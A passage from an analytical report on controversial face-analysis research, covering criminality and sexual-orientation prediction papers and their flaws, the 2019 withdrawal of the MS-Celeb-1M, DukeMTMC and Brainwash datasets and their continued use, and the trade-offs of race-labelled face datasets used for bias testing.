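In their reply to critics, Wu and Zhang explained that the criminals' pictures were government identity photos, while organisations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken most of the non-criminals' pictures for their websites. People who pose for an employer's website have a reason to look friendly. Wu and Zhang had found that the criminals had a more curved upper lip and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A slight smile among the non-criminals could explain both. Wu and Zhang's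 Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in composite pictures of the two groups, but found the non-criminals "somewhat more relaxed". About half of the non-criminals also had university degrees. Wu and Zhang admitted that they could not control for social class, and guessed that accuracy would fall if they did.

Wu and Zhang ran two checks, but neither solves the problem. When they gave the photographs random labels, the programs did no better than chance, which suggests that the programs had not simply memorised their examples. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so this check could not detect a program that was recognising police photographs. Wu and Zhang also added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, which lowered the best program's accuracy to 77 percent, but this kind of noise doesn't remove a relaxed expression.

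The labels were doubtful as well. The wanted suspects had presumably not yet stood trial. Privacy International's *Chinese researchers claim AI can spot criminal faces* reports criminologists' warnings that the results might reflect the prejudices of police, prosecutors and courts about what criminals look like. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating a conviction as the truth was "a serious oversight". They also required the people in the photographs to be Chinese but did not specify an ethnic group. If minorities were more common in the police pictures, the program could have learned to recognise them.

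Wu and Zhang said they strongly opposed any practical use of their method. They calculated that if 0.36 percent of men were criminals and the program wrongly flagged 7 percent of the rest, only 4.39 percent of the men it flagged would be criminals. As with the Dalian study, the low percentage doesn't make the program harmless. Wu and Zhang posted the paper themselves, so no editor had to decide whether to release it, and it is still online.

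### A 97 percent result and how to reproduce it

In 2020 Springer Nature's *Journal of Big Data* published a study by Hashemi and Hall that reported 97 percent accuracy on the same task. They used 5,000 mugshots from a database of the US standards agency NIST and 5,000 faces from five research datasets. Bowyer and colleagues show that the two halves differed in several ways unrelated to crime. The mugshots were printed photographs digitised with one model of camera, while the other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras. The mugshots were originally black and white, whereas Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour, and the two halves also had different file formats.

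Hashemi and Hall noticed that the sources differed, but thought this "might have slightly contributed" to the result. Bowyer and colleagues tested how much this difference could contribute. They took 1,721 mugshots from the NIST database and 1,721 pictures from an ordinary face dataset, and trained a much simpler program to separate them, which it did with 95.86 percent accuracy. Then they gave the program 689 faces from a third dataset, whose subjects had almost certainly never been convicted of anything, and it labelled 63 percent of them criminal.

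This shows that a score in the high nineties is no evidence of anything about criminals, though it doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's program worked the same way. The paper had other problems that reviewers could have caught. Hashemi and Hall reported obtaining 8,401 mugshots from NIST, whose web page lists 3,248 for that database. Also, a mugshot records an arrest, not a conviction, and the database's documentation does not mention convictions.

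The authors agreed to retract the paper. The notice, *Retraction to: J Big Data*, gives only one reason, that they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using "human biometric data". It does not mention the mismatched photographs or what police might do with such a program. As in most of the genetics cases, better paperwork would have removed the stated reason for retraction. An American ethics board might well have exempted the study because it reused existing pictures, but the paper would still have been wrong.

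Bowyer and colleagues think no dataset could make it possible to detect criminality from faces. They imagine five photographs of one person: before any thought of crime, after planning one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. A developer has to decide which of these show a criminal, although the face doesn't change at any of those moments. The answer can also depend on where the person lives, since some American states allow marijuana and others punish its use.

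They suggest that researchers who are not convinced compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. They also propose that reviewers reject any paper that uses machine learning to predict labels for images if the images for each label come from a different source. This rule is easy to apply and would have stopped both criminality papers.

Careful reviewing would do little against ethnic targeting, though. The Dalian researchers photographed all three groups of students at the same university, so their paper would probably have passed. Bowyer and colleagues themselves count Hikvision's Uyghur detector among the technologies that "do actually work", although there is little public evidence of its accuracy. Reviewers can easily reject criminality papers on scientific grounds because criminality isn't visible in a face, but ethnicity partly is, so careful reviewing would tend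 to let through the most accurate ethnicity classifiers.

### The Harrisburg paper and the open letter

In May 2020 Harrisburg University, in Pennsylvania, announced that two professors and a doctoral student who had been a New York police officer had built software to predict whether someone was likely to be a criminal. The university said the software had "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias" and was intended to help the police prevent crime, according to the press release reproduced in Improbable Research's *Software that predicts whether you look like, and so will be, a criminal* (2020). Biometric Update's *Biometric software that allegedly predicts criminals based on their face* reported that the paper was to appear in a Springer Nature book series.

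The Coalition for Critical Technology organised an open letter calling on Springer to withdraw the paper and condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. The signers also wanted all publishers to refuse similar studies. More than 1,000 people, including machine learning researchers, sociologists and historians, had signed when the letter came out on June 23, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Race science?* (2020). The count later reached at least 1,700, according to Eloti Designs' copy of a BBC report, *Facial recognition to 'predict criminals' sparks row over AI bias*.

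Their main argument was that the labels, which come from arrest and court records, "reflect who police choose to arrest, how judges choose to rule" (letter quoted in Vice's *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime*). Suppose two ethnic groups of equal size commit crimes at the same rate, but the police arrest members of one group twice as often. Two thirds of the mugshots will then show that group. If a researcher mixes the mugshots with an equal number of photos of people never arrested, a program that labels everyone in the over-policed group a criminal, and nobody else, will be right about 58 percent of the time, even though it has learned only to detect ethnicity. Testing it on more mugshots would not reveal the problem, because the test would contain the same bias.

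Some of the signers' claims were stronger than this argument supports. Audrey Beard, one of the organisers, told Vice there is "simply no way" to build such a system without racial bias. That is probably true of systems trained on American arrest records. Bowyer and colleagues make a better case against the whole line of research, one that would hold even in a country whose police were perfectly fair.

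Springer Nature said the paper had been submitted to a conference whose proceedings it planned to publish, and that reviewers had rejected it after a "thorough peer review process". According to a later statement in MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020), the publisher had never accepted the paper. The series editor decided on June 16 to reject it and told the authors on June 22, the day before the letter came out.

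If those dates are right, the published letter did not cause the rejection. Public pressure still could have, because people had been criticising the press release since May, and the organisers had probably circulated the letter for some time to collect so many names. Springer did not publish the reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers objected to the method, the data or the purpose. Outsiders can't judge the paper themselves either, because Harrisburg took down its press release, and both the university and one of the authors declined to give MIT Technology Review a copy of the paper.

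If publishers met the demand to refuse all similar studies, they would need an exception for research that tests whether programs can read such traits from faces. Bowyer and colleagues, for example, had to train a program to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" to show that such programs don't work. But some of the people who claim that the programs work would say that they were testing this too. Wu and Zhang did say so, writing that they had expected their experiment to refute the idea that faces reveal character.

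### Sexual orientation and the case for warning people

In September 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a preprint about software that guessed sexual orientation from faces. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facial recognition is getting incredibly powerful and ever more controversial* (2017), they had trained it on 130,741 pictures from dating sites, where people say whom they are looking for. With one picture per person, the software distinguished gay from heterosexual men 81 percent of the time and women 71 percent of the time. With five pictures, the figures rose to 91 and 83 percent. People judging single pictures scored 61 percent for men and 54 percent for women.

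The Economist's *Advances in AI are used to spot signs of sexuality* explains that the 91 percent figure applies when the software is shown two men, one of whom is known to be gay. Picking gay men out of a crowd is much harder. The study also covered only white people and only two categories of sexual orientation.

Two large American gay rights organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the study "junk science". The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published it anyway. Wang and Kosinski argued that companies and governments were already using software to detect intimate traits, and so, as they wrote in the abstract quoted by The New Yorker, "our findings expose a threat". They had used easily obtainable technology and thought people needed to know what it could do.

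The argument for publishing such work as a warning is serious. If a government can already do something in secret, a paper that demonstrates it gives the government little and may help everyone else. But the paper also showed governments that hadn't thought of the idea that it was feasible. And a warning helps only if people can act on it. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality can take his pictures off a dating site, but he can't avoid every camera.

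The defence also depends on what the software had detected. In January 2018 Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that it had mostly detected how people presented themselves. According to Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation*, they found that a handful of yes-or-no questions about presentation did almost as well as the software. The possible cues include glasses, facial hair, makeup and the angle from which people photograph themselves, which changes the apparent shape of a face. Wang and Kosinski had reported that the outline of the face alone was informative about men's sexual orientation, but a habit of holding the camera higher or lower could produce that result without any difference in bone structure.

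Wang and Kosinski had themselves listed grooming style among the cues, alongside fixed features such as the shape of the nose. So the disagreement was over how much of the result came from the fixed features. The more they contributed, the greater the threat, because someone hiding their orientation can change their glasses but not their nose. The study also did not show that the software would work on people who keep their orientation secret, whom a warning is most meant to protect. Its subjects had stated on a dating site whom they were looking for, and people who keep it secret may present themselves differently.

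Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note*, last updated in March 2022, lists two successful replications with independently collected data, one of them Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019). The result was therefore not a quirk of one set of pictures. But if gay and straight people tend to present themselves differently, a second set of pictures will usually contain the same differences, so success on new data doesn't show what the software is using. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) makes the broader criticism that studies of this kind strip away the social context in which people signal their orientation.

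The warning defence would be weak for most research on ethnicity classification. The *New York Times* and IPVM exposed the Chinese systems without building a classifier. Reports like theirs warn people about a real system without giving its users a new method.

### What the four outcomes have in common

| Paper | What happened | Stated reason | What stayed available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Zhang, criminality | Stayed on a preprint server | None; no editor was involved | Paper, with the authors' reply |
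| Wang and Kosinski, sexual orientation | Published despite protests | Authors said it warned of a threat | Paper and anonymised data |
| Harrisburg, criminality | Rejected before publication | Peer review, without details | Press release, in copies |
| Hashemi and Hall, criminality | Retracted by its authors | No ethics approval | Paper, marked as retracted |

Only the Harrisburg paper stayed out of circulation, and that was possible because its authors had not posted it as a preprint. Springer Nature handled both papers in the table that were rejected or retracted, and it did not publicly give the danger of police use as the reason in either case. These cases are therefore weak precedents for refusing an ethnicity paper that is accurate, properly approved and dangerous.

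### Whether the work stopped

Researchers continued to publish on criminality. In January 2022, *Pre-Trained Language Transformers are Universal Image Classifiers* described using pretrained models to detect criminal tendencies from faces. An undated University of Houston poster, *Felon prediction with CNN variants*, reports 73.91 percent accuracy, also with a pretrained model. Such models are freely available, so students can now take on this task as a project.

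Alshahrani, Albarakati and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Neural Networks for Criminal Propensity Detection*, reported accuracy of up to 93 percent. They took their photos of criminals from the Illinois Department of Corrections and their photos of non-criminals from an unrelated research dataset, a mistake that Bowyer and colleagues had exposed four years earlier. They summarised Hashemi and Hall's results without mentioning the retraction. They also cited Bowyer and colleagues as having demonstrated the "potential" of such systems, though that paper argues the opposite.

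The same article describes a 2024 model by James and colleagues intended to detect criminal tendencies in 7,070 pictures from a dataset made for recognising facial expressions. In May 2025 *Scientific Reports*, another Springer Nature journal, published Raval, Jadav and colleagues' *Criminal emotion detection framework using convolutional neural network for public safety*. This shows that work on faces and crime can still get into a large journal. It doesn't show that the publisher now accepts the research it turned down in 2020, because detecting an emotion is a different task from predicting who will become a criminal.

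These examples can't show whether the letter reduced the amount of this research. Some researchers may have dropped unannounced projects, and the large publishers may have quietly rejected papers. Alshahrani and colleagues published in a much less prominent journal than Hashemi and Hall did, which would fit the idea that the letter pushed such work into smaller journals, but there is no sign that a larger journal had rejected their paper first.

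Researchers continued to work on other traits. According to Alshahrani and colleagues, one team predicted the political ideology of Danish candidates from 5,230 photographs and was right 61 percent of the time. The subtitle of *AI, Entrepreneurs, and Privacy* (2024), "Deep Learning Outperforms Humans in Detecting Entrepreneurs from Image Data", closely resembles the title of Wang and Kosinski's paper. Its title suggests that the privacy argument can accompany research on almost any trait, including one for which hardly anyone is persecuted.

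Retraction ought to be more effective against criminality papers than against ethnicity papers. An ethnicity classifier still works after its paper is retracted, but a criminality detector never worked, so a company selling one depends on buyers believing the science. Some companies have found buyers for similar ideas. In *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, Sublime (2024) names Faception and HireVue among the commercial products marketed as inferring traits from faces, and notes that employers can use such products in hiring.

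## Face datasets withdrawn in 2019 and their continued use

In spring 2019 Microsoft, Duke University and Stanford University each took a dataset of images of people offline, after reports that Chinese surveillance companies and military academics had used them. Researchers were still publishing work based on two of the three datasets in late 2026. Withdrawing a dataset should restrict use more than retracting a paper does, because engineers can't train a program on photographs they don't have, while a retracted paper usually stays readable and people can still use its method.

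### The three datasets

| Dataset | Made at | Source of images | Size | Surveillance and military users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | Microsoft Research | The web | About 10 million images of 100,000 people | SenseTime, Megvii, Huawei; China's National University of Defense Technology |
| DukeMTMC (2016) | Duke University, with an Italian university | Eight campus cameras | Over 2 million video frames of about 2,000 people | SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision, CloudWalk; two Chinese military academies |
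| Brainwash (2015) | Stanford University | A café webcam | 11,917 images with 81,973 marked heads | Megvii; China's National University of Defense Technology |

Microsoft researchers built the MS-Celeb-1M dataset to train and test face recognition. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how they selected the million people in Freebase, an online database of facts, who appeared most often on the web, and released pictures of the top 100,000. They wanted to help university groups, which had nothing like the private collections of large companies. Google's held at least 100 million images. They chose celebrities partly because they could share those pictures publicly, unlike the labelled faces that a "security department" may hold for identifying criminals.

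Adam Harvey, an American researcher in Berlin, investigated all three datasets. *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) reports 69,219 pictures of 798 journalists, and about a hundred pictures each of well-known critics of surveillance, such as the filmmaker Laura Poitras. For the other 900,000 people, Microsoft released only names. Some people the press described as being in the dataset, such as the writer Shoshana Zuboff, were only on this list of names. Others could still search the web for pictures of the people listed. Researchers at SenseTime's joint laboratory with the Chinese University of Hong Kong collected about 7 million more pictures of another 285,000 people this way.

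DukeMTMC (for "multi-target, multi-camera") is a video dataset for research on following people from one camera to the next. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019) reports that the researchers recorded 85 minutes from each of eight cameras on one day in March 2014, when they knew students would be walking between classes. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation paid for the study. Carlo Tomasi, the professor in charge, wrote in The Duke Chronicle's *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019) that the aim was to analyse moving objects, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". But Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) points out that the dataset's creators published a follow-up in 2017 about analysing crowds and social gatherings for "surveillance and security applications".

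Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace confirmed that roughly 300 papers had used DukeMTMC. Researchers in China accounted for 143 of them and researchers in the United States for 57. The American users included Microsoft and the Department of Homeland Security, and Harvey notes that their technical reasons for using the data were the same as those of the Chinese companies.

The Brainwash images came from a San Francisco café's livestream, and the Stanford researchers used them to train a program to find heads in a crowd. The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020) reports that most of the faces are too blurry to distinguish. Stanford told the newspaper that federal rules did not require the customers' consent, because the researchers had used existing public images.

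None of these datasets was made for sorting people by ethnicity, so their connection to ethnic targeting is mostly indirect. Better face recognition or re-identification helps police follow people they have already chosen. The clearest exception is a SenseTime paper that Harvey found, which used MS-Celeb-1M to develop software that inferred race, narrow eyes and the size of the nose and chin. The paper is evidence of what the company researched, but it doesn't show that any product SenseTime sold to the police was trained on Microsoft's pictures.

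### The investigations and the withdrawals

Harvey and LaPlace published their findings on a website called Megapixels, later Exposing.ai. They looked up the papers that cited each dataset, checked which ones had used it, and mapped the authors' institutions. By April 2019, Harvey had collected more than 300 face datasets and about 5,000 papers citing them. That month the *Financial Times* published an investigation based on this work, which The Irish Times also ran as *Who's using your face?*. The *Financial Times* also reported that month that Microsoft researchers in Beijing had written three papers with academics from the National University of Defense Technology, which China's top military body controls. Microsoft replied that the research complied with the law and that the company published such work "so that everyone can benefit", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft worked with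 Chinese military university on AI*.

Published accounts date the withdrawals to April, May or June 2019. Duke's date is certain because a university vice president told The Duke Chronicle that the website came down on April 25. Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention* gives both May and June, but June is only when Tomasi apologised and the *Financial Times* reported all three deletions.

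Microsoft published no date for the removal of its dataset. The *Financial Times*, in a report reprinted by The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, said the company removed the data days after an earlier *Financial Times* article described its use by companies. That suggests April, and Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*, also says the dataset was public until April. Harvey gives May in one update and April in a later one, perhaps because Harvey noticed the removal in May. Stanford removed its dataset last, probably in May. The Stanford Daily dates the removal to a month after the *Financial Times* mentioned the dataset, and Harvey's *Brainwash Dataset* (2021) says the images were gone by June 2.

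The three institutions gave different reasons. Microsoft said that the site was for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had since left. It also said it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suspected that the company's lawyers were worried about EU data protection law, but Microsoft said it knew of no such problem.

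Duke withdrew its dataset because of a breach of research ethics. Its ethics board had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and sharing the data only on request, but the researchers filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. They had put up posters telling people how to have their data erased, but nobody asked for this. Tomasi took full responsibility for the breach. Stanford's catalogue entry, *Brainwash dataset* (Stewart, 2015), says only that the university removed the data "at the request of the depositor".

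None of these explanations mentions police or military use, although the timing suggests that press coverage prompted all three withdrawals. Because the explanations included no objection to surveillance, a researcher who already had the files could reasonably conclude that Duke withdrew its dataset over a paperwork problem and Microsoft withdrew its dataset because a competition had ended.

### Counting the uses that continued

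Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied how MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were used after their withdrawal. They also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older collection of news photographs that its creators have not withdrawn. They listed datasets and models derived from these three, and used an academic search engine to find papers citing the originals or the derivatives. They then sampled 20 percent of the papers for each dataset, up to a maximum of 400, and checked what each paper had used. The sample contained 946 papers, with 276 related to MS-Celeb-1M, 275 to DukeMTMC and 400 to Labeled Faces in the Wild. A few papers were in more than one group.

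A sample of one-fifth of the collected papers included 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, counting derived datasets and pretrained models. The full collections probably included about 270 and 365 such uses that year.

Few of these papers used the original files. Of the 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M, 11 involved the original dataset, 17 involved derived datasets and 26 involved pretrained models. For DukeMTMC, 72 of the 73 uses involved derived datasets, and 63 of those involved DukeMTMC-ReID. If the withdrawals had erased every copy of the original datasets but left the derived datasets and pretrained models, they would have prevented at most 11 of the 54 uses and one of the 73.

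Peng and colleagues treat their numbers as lower bounds. The search engine they used doesn't index every paper, and when they collected their list in December 2020, it hadn't yet added all of that year's work. They searched for papers citing a derived dataset only if that dataset had at least 100 citations, and they know of no way to find every derived dataset. In 42 of 446 cases they couldn't tell which version a paper had used, often because its authors had confused an original dataset with one derived from it.

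A count of papers may miss the users who matter most. Harvey reports that links to two papers from the National University of Defense Technology that cited Brainwash disappeared from the same search engine in 2019. More importantly, the count leaves out companies and police forces that use the data without publishing. Neither Duke nor Stanford tracked who downloaded their data, so their records can't fill this gap.

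These figures are lower bounds on use of the datasets, but they may overstate how often researchers deliberately disregarded the withdrawals. A paper that appeared early in 2020 could have been under review before April 2019, and the researchers may never have heard that the dataset had been withdrawn. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this.

Their year-by-year count ends in 2020, and nobody seems to have published a later one. An earlier blog post by the same researchers, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after its removal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked for software that still used withdrawn datasets. Searching a code-sharing site for the datasets' names turned up only tools for cleaning the data. It took a general web search to find systems that used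 the datasets, which suggests that such use is hard to track.

### Copies, derived datasets and trained models

The simplest reason the withdrawals failed is that people already had copies. "You can’t make a data set disappear", Harvey told the *Financial Times*, because it is on hard drives all over the world. Someone soon reposted MS-Celeb-1M, and by June 10, 2019 people had downloaded the new copy 44 times. That October, a face recognition contest that advertised prizes from Huawei and DeepGlint offered entrants cropped faces from the dataset. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that used MS-Celeb-1M for training, and they released a smaller version of it, according to Harvey. Since the withdrawal did not stop Microsoft's own staff from using the dataset, it was unlikely to stop other companies such as SenseTime.

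Derived datasets often have different owners and names from the originals. DukeMTMC-ReID consists of pictures of each person from different cameras, cut out of the original video using its labels. Peng and colleagues think a program could cut out such pictures at far less cost than filming and labelling new video. This dataset suited re-identification better than the original did, so it became more popular and no longer depended on Duke's website.

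Peng and colleagues examined 41 datasets and models derived from the three original datasets. They judged that 21 enabled a new use that could raise ethical concerns. Seven added labels, and three of those labelled race or ethnicity, which the original creators may never have intended.

A trained model can remain useful even if every copy of the photographs disappears. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the model until it gives similar results for photographs of the same person. Deleting the photographs doesn't change those numbers, and the model also works on people who were never in the dataset. A model trained mostly on American and British actors can help match the faces of students in Ürümqi, though perhaps less accurately. To undo this, the dataset's creators would have to find everyone with the model and persuade them to delete it or retrain it on other data.

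Licences did little to prevent the datasets' continued use. Duke's licence allowed people to share and adapt its data for non-commercial purposes, so it permitted the derived datasets. Microsoft prohibited redistribution, but people redistributed its data anyway. When the two websites closed, the official copies of the licences disappeared with them, so later users could not easily find the terms.

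Models were even less likely to be released under the original terms. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three kept the dataset's restriction to non-commercial use. Nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. It is legally unclear whether licences on photographs also cover models trained on them. Peng and colleagues found one answer on a discussion site claiming that nearly everyone assumes they don't, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

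This evidence is anecdotal, but Microsoft did not set a strict example. In 2017 it ran a competition using the dataset, and a Beijing company won. A ban on commercial use also wouldn't cover a police force that built its own system, because police use isn't normally commercial.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

DukeMTMC is still a standard test in person re-identification. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (November 2026) describes DukeMTMC-ReID as one of three "widely used" datasets. *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (September 2026) also tests on it, and *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) includes it among nine datasets for comparing models. Another version, for recognising people who are partly hidden from view, appears in *A Re-ranking Method using K-nearest Weighted Fusion for Person Re-identification*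 (2025).

Some authors mention the withdrawal and use the data anyway. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) notes that Duke retracted the dataset, but still compares methods by their results on it because it was one of the two datasets used most in the work it reviews. *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) says that DukeMTMC-ReID "is not public" but reports results on it.

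Two papers from 2026 used data derived from MS-Celeb-1M, which was withdrawn in 2019. Babnik, Boutros and colleagues trained on such data for *FunFace*, noted the withdrawal and declined to pass the data on. *How Private is Private?*, which tests ways of hiding identity in pictures, acknowledged that the people in the data had not consented. *VOIDFace* (2025) proposes a way for people to withdraw their faces from training data, yet it lists MS-Celeb-1M among popular public datasets without treating it as withdrawn.

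These examples show that the practice continues, but not whether it is becoming more or less common. Researchers seem to keep using DukeMTMC mostly for practical reasons. To show that a new method is better than an old one, they need to test both on the same pictures, and years of earlier results are on DukeMTMC. *What really matters for person re-identification?* (2025) adds that DukeMTMC and Market-1501 are the only datasets with usable labels for attributes of the people in them.

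Surveillance companies would have alternatives even if all of this use stopped. Market-1501 shows 1,501 people filmed by six cameras at Tsinghua University in Beijing. MSMT17 contains 126,441 images of 4,101 people, more than three times as many images as DukeMTMC-ReID. Both appear alongside the Duke data in recent papers, so a company could test its software on them now. Many companies also have private data, and police contracts can give them access to video far more relevant than Duke's.

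Artificial faces are another substitute. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), synthetic datasets often contain more than a million images, and programs trained on them sometimes do better than programs trained on a well-known set of about half a million real faces. Synthetic faces are a gain for privacy, although the software that generates them was usually trained on real people's faces, and many of those people never consented. They don't protect people under surveillance, because face recognition works just as well on those people when it is trained on artificial faces.

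In terms of the formula for harmful use, the three withdrawals were unlikely to have blocked access to the datasets, and a substitute was likely to be available anyway. There is no public evidence that any police force lost a capability because of them.

### Reasons to withdraw a dataset anyway

Withdrawing a dataset ends its creators' endorsement, which may change what other researchers consider acceptable. It also gives conferences a simple test, because a reviewer can see that a paper uses a withdrawn dataset without having to predict what the police will do with the paper. Some conferences now tell authors which datasets to avoid. Peng and colleagues recommend that programme committees make authors name their datasets, justify the choice and check whether the creators have withdrawn them.

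The continued use of DukeMTMC is only weak evidence against this argument, because neither Duke nor Microsoft asked people to stop using the data. The creators of Tiny Images, a dataset withdrawn over offensive labels and a lack of consent, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. A clear request takes little effort, and people who kept using the data could at least no longer say they didn't know they had been asked to stop.

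A conference ban would probably reduce the use of DukeMTMC more than the use of MS-Celeb-1M. Re-identification papers usually name their test data because they use it to compare their results with earlier work. A paper that starts from a pretrained face model may not mention the images used to train it, and its authors may not know what they were. A ban on either dataset would influence academics who want to publish, but Hikvision could still test its cameras in private.

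Some object to deleting datasets because it prevents later audits. Peng and colleagues cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who argue that researchers need to be able to study the datasets that everyday systems rely on. Harvey had to search the data to count the journalists in MS-Celeb-1M. Without the files, outsiders can't check how many people from a minority a dataset includes, or whether it includes their own faces.

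*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that when creators withdraw a dataset, the repository that hosted it should keep a permanent page with the reasons, the rules for any remaining use and the original description. This would have prevented much of the confusion over the Duke and Microsoft datasets, but it is only a partial solution because auditors need the images to examine the faces.

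Auditors could still get a copy of MS-Celeb-1M because copies continue to circulate. But a careful university researcher is more likely to respect a withdrawal than a surveillance company is, so deletion may hinder audits more than surveillance. Creators could avoid this by keeping one copy and letting auditors apply to examine it. Duke's ethics board had approved a similar arrangement, not limited to auditors, when it allowed the researchers to share their data only on request.

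## Race-labelled face datasets and restricted release

Without photographs labelled by race, it is much harder for researchers to test how well face recognition works for each group. But an engineer can use the same photographs to train an ethnicity classifier, which may help a police force sort a crowd by ethnicity. This makes race-labelled datasets the hardest case for publication controls.

### Where the labels come from

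FairFace and RFW, which was introduced in *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), are among the best known race-labelled face datasets. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent dataset of the same name, from Brazil.

| Dataset | Size | Categories | Who or what assigned them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace | 108,501 images | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | Crowd workers |
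| RFW | About 40,000 images of 12,000 people | Caucasian, Asian, Indian, African | Nationality records and a commercial race classifier |
| UFPR-PEs | 547,519 video images of 5,103 people | White, black, *parda*, yellow, indigenous | The people themselves |

Kärkkäinen and Joo, who built *FairFace*, had three crowd workers label each picture and accepted a label if at least two agreed. They then trained a program on these labels and manually rechecked the pictures where its labels differed from the workers'. They released the dataset publicly. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a catalogue of such datasets, records that other researchers later used software to add skin tone labels to the faces.

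RFW took its pictures from MS-Celeb-1M a few months before Microsoft withdrew that dataset. It selected Asians and Indians by nationality, and used Face++, a commercial tool, to estimate who was Caucasian or African. It kept a person only if Face++ assigned most of that person's pictures to the same race, and some uncertain cases were checked by hand. Some of the labels in this test for racial bias therefore came from a race classifier, whose mistakes could have ended up in the test. Face++ is a product of Megvii, the company behind the "Uyghur alert" that passed a test on Huawei's equipment.

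RFW is still in use. *Frequency Matters* (2025) tests programs on it after training them on BUPT-Balancedface, which has 1.2 million images of 28,000 people in the same four groups. A group in Madrid created DiveFace in 2019 from an older collection called MegaFace, to train "discrimination-aware" face recognition. Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021) traces that collection's 4.75 million faces to photographs people had shared on Flickr.

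The people in UFPR-PEs are elected Brazilian politicians, who declared their race or colour in official election records. One category, *parda*, has no direct equivalent in American or European datasets. Self-declared labels avoid guesswork, but Diano and colleagues warn that quotas and public funding may influence what a politician declares. They share the data on request, for academic purposes only.

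### Why a bias test needs the labels

Suppose a program makes mistakes on 1 percent of people in the majority and 10 percent of people in a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Its overall error rate is 1.9 percent, which looks good. A tester can discover the 10 percent only by knowing which people belong to the minority. Kärkkäinen and Joo measure the gap with a simple formula:

**Disparity = the largest value, over all pairs of groups, of log(accuracy for one group ÷ accuracy for the other)**

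The disparity is zero if the program is equally accurate for every group. If it is 99 percent accurate for one group and 90 percent accurate for another, the disparity is about 0.095. Calculating each group's accuracy separately requires labels.

The results can be useful. Diano and colleagues found that a widely used type of face recognition model identified politicians of every group almost perfectly in clear and moderately difficult pictures. In the worst 5 percent of images, its first guess was right only 19 percent of the time, and it did best on white politicians and worst on those who had declared themselves yellow or indigenous. Street cameras often produce poor pictures, so a test on clean portraits could miss differences that matter to someone the police might wrongly stop. The ranking changed in another test, where the person might not be in the database at all, and the model did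 best on indigenous politicians.

Wiley defended the Dalian study by appealing to diversity. That defence is much stronger for these datasets, because the Dalian study did nothing to make face recognition fairer. Kärkkäinen and Joo trained several programs to recognise gender, and the accuracy of the one trained on FairFace differed by less than 1 percent between white and non-white people. Programs trained on older datasets did worse on non-white faces.

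Skin colour labels would be less useful than race labels for ethnic targeting, but they would also hide some of the bias. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin colour in their photographs and found that it could not separate East Asian people from white people. A tester with only skin colour labels could easily miss that a program fails on East Asian faces.

### How the labels carry over

The same race-labelled face files can be used, unchanged, to group a program's results by race when testing for bias or to train a program to predict race from faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo, who created FairFace, trained a race classifier partly because social scientists wanted to estimate the demographics of people in online photographs. They also noted that most commercial providers had stopped offering race classifiers after scandals over racial bias. FairFace gave anyone the means to build one. *Exploring Vision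 Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* used the dataset in 2024 to assess how well a model called FaceScanPaliGemma classifies faces by race.

None of these datasets has a label for Uyghurs, whom FairFace's annotators might have called East Asian, Middle Eastern or white. A company building a Uyghur alarm would still need images of Uyghur faces, and the Chinese police already have their own labels. The company might need fewer images if it started with a model already trained on broad racial categories.

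The danger is greater where the persecuted group matches one of the broad categories. Police in a mostly Arab country who wanted to pick out Black migrants could use FairFace's labels as they are. If those police had no ethnic records of their own, restricting such a dataset might hinder them more than it would hinder the police in Xinjiang.

### Request and approval

Researchers who want UFPR-PEs have to apply to its creators. This prevents anonymous downloads and lets the creators turn down a police contractor. It also delays honest users somewhat, and journalists or independent auditors may not qualify as academics.

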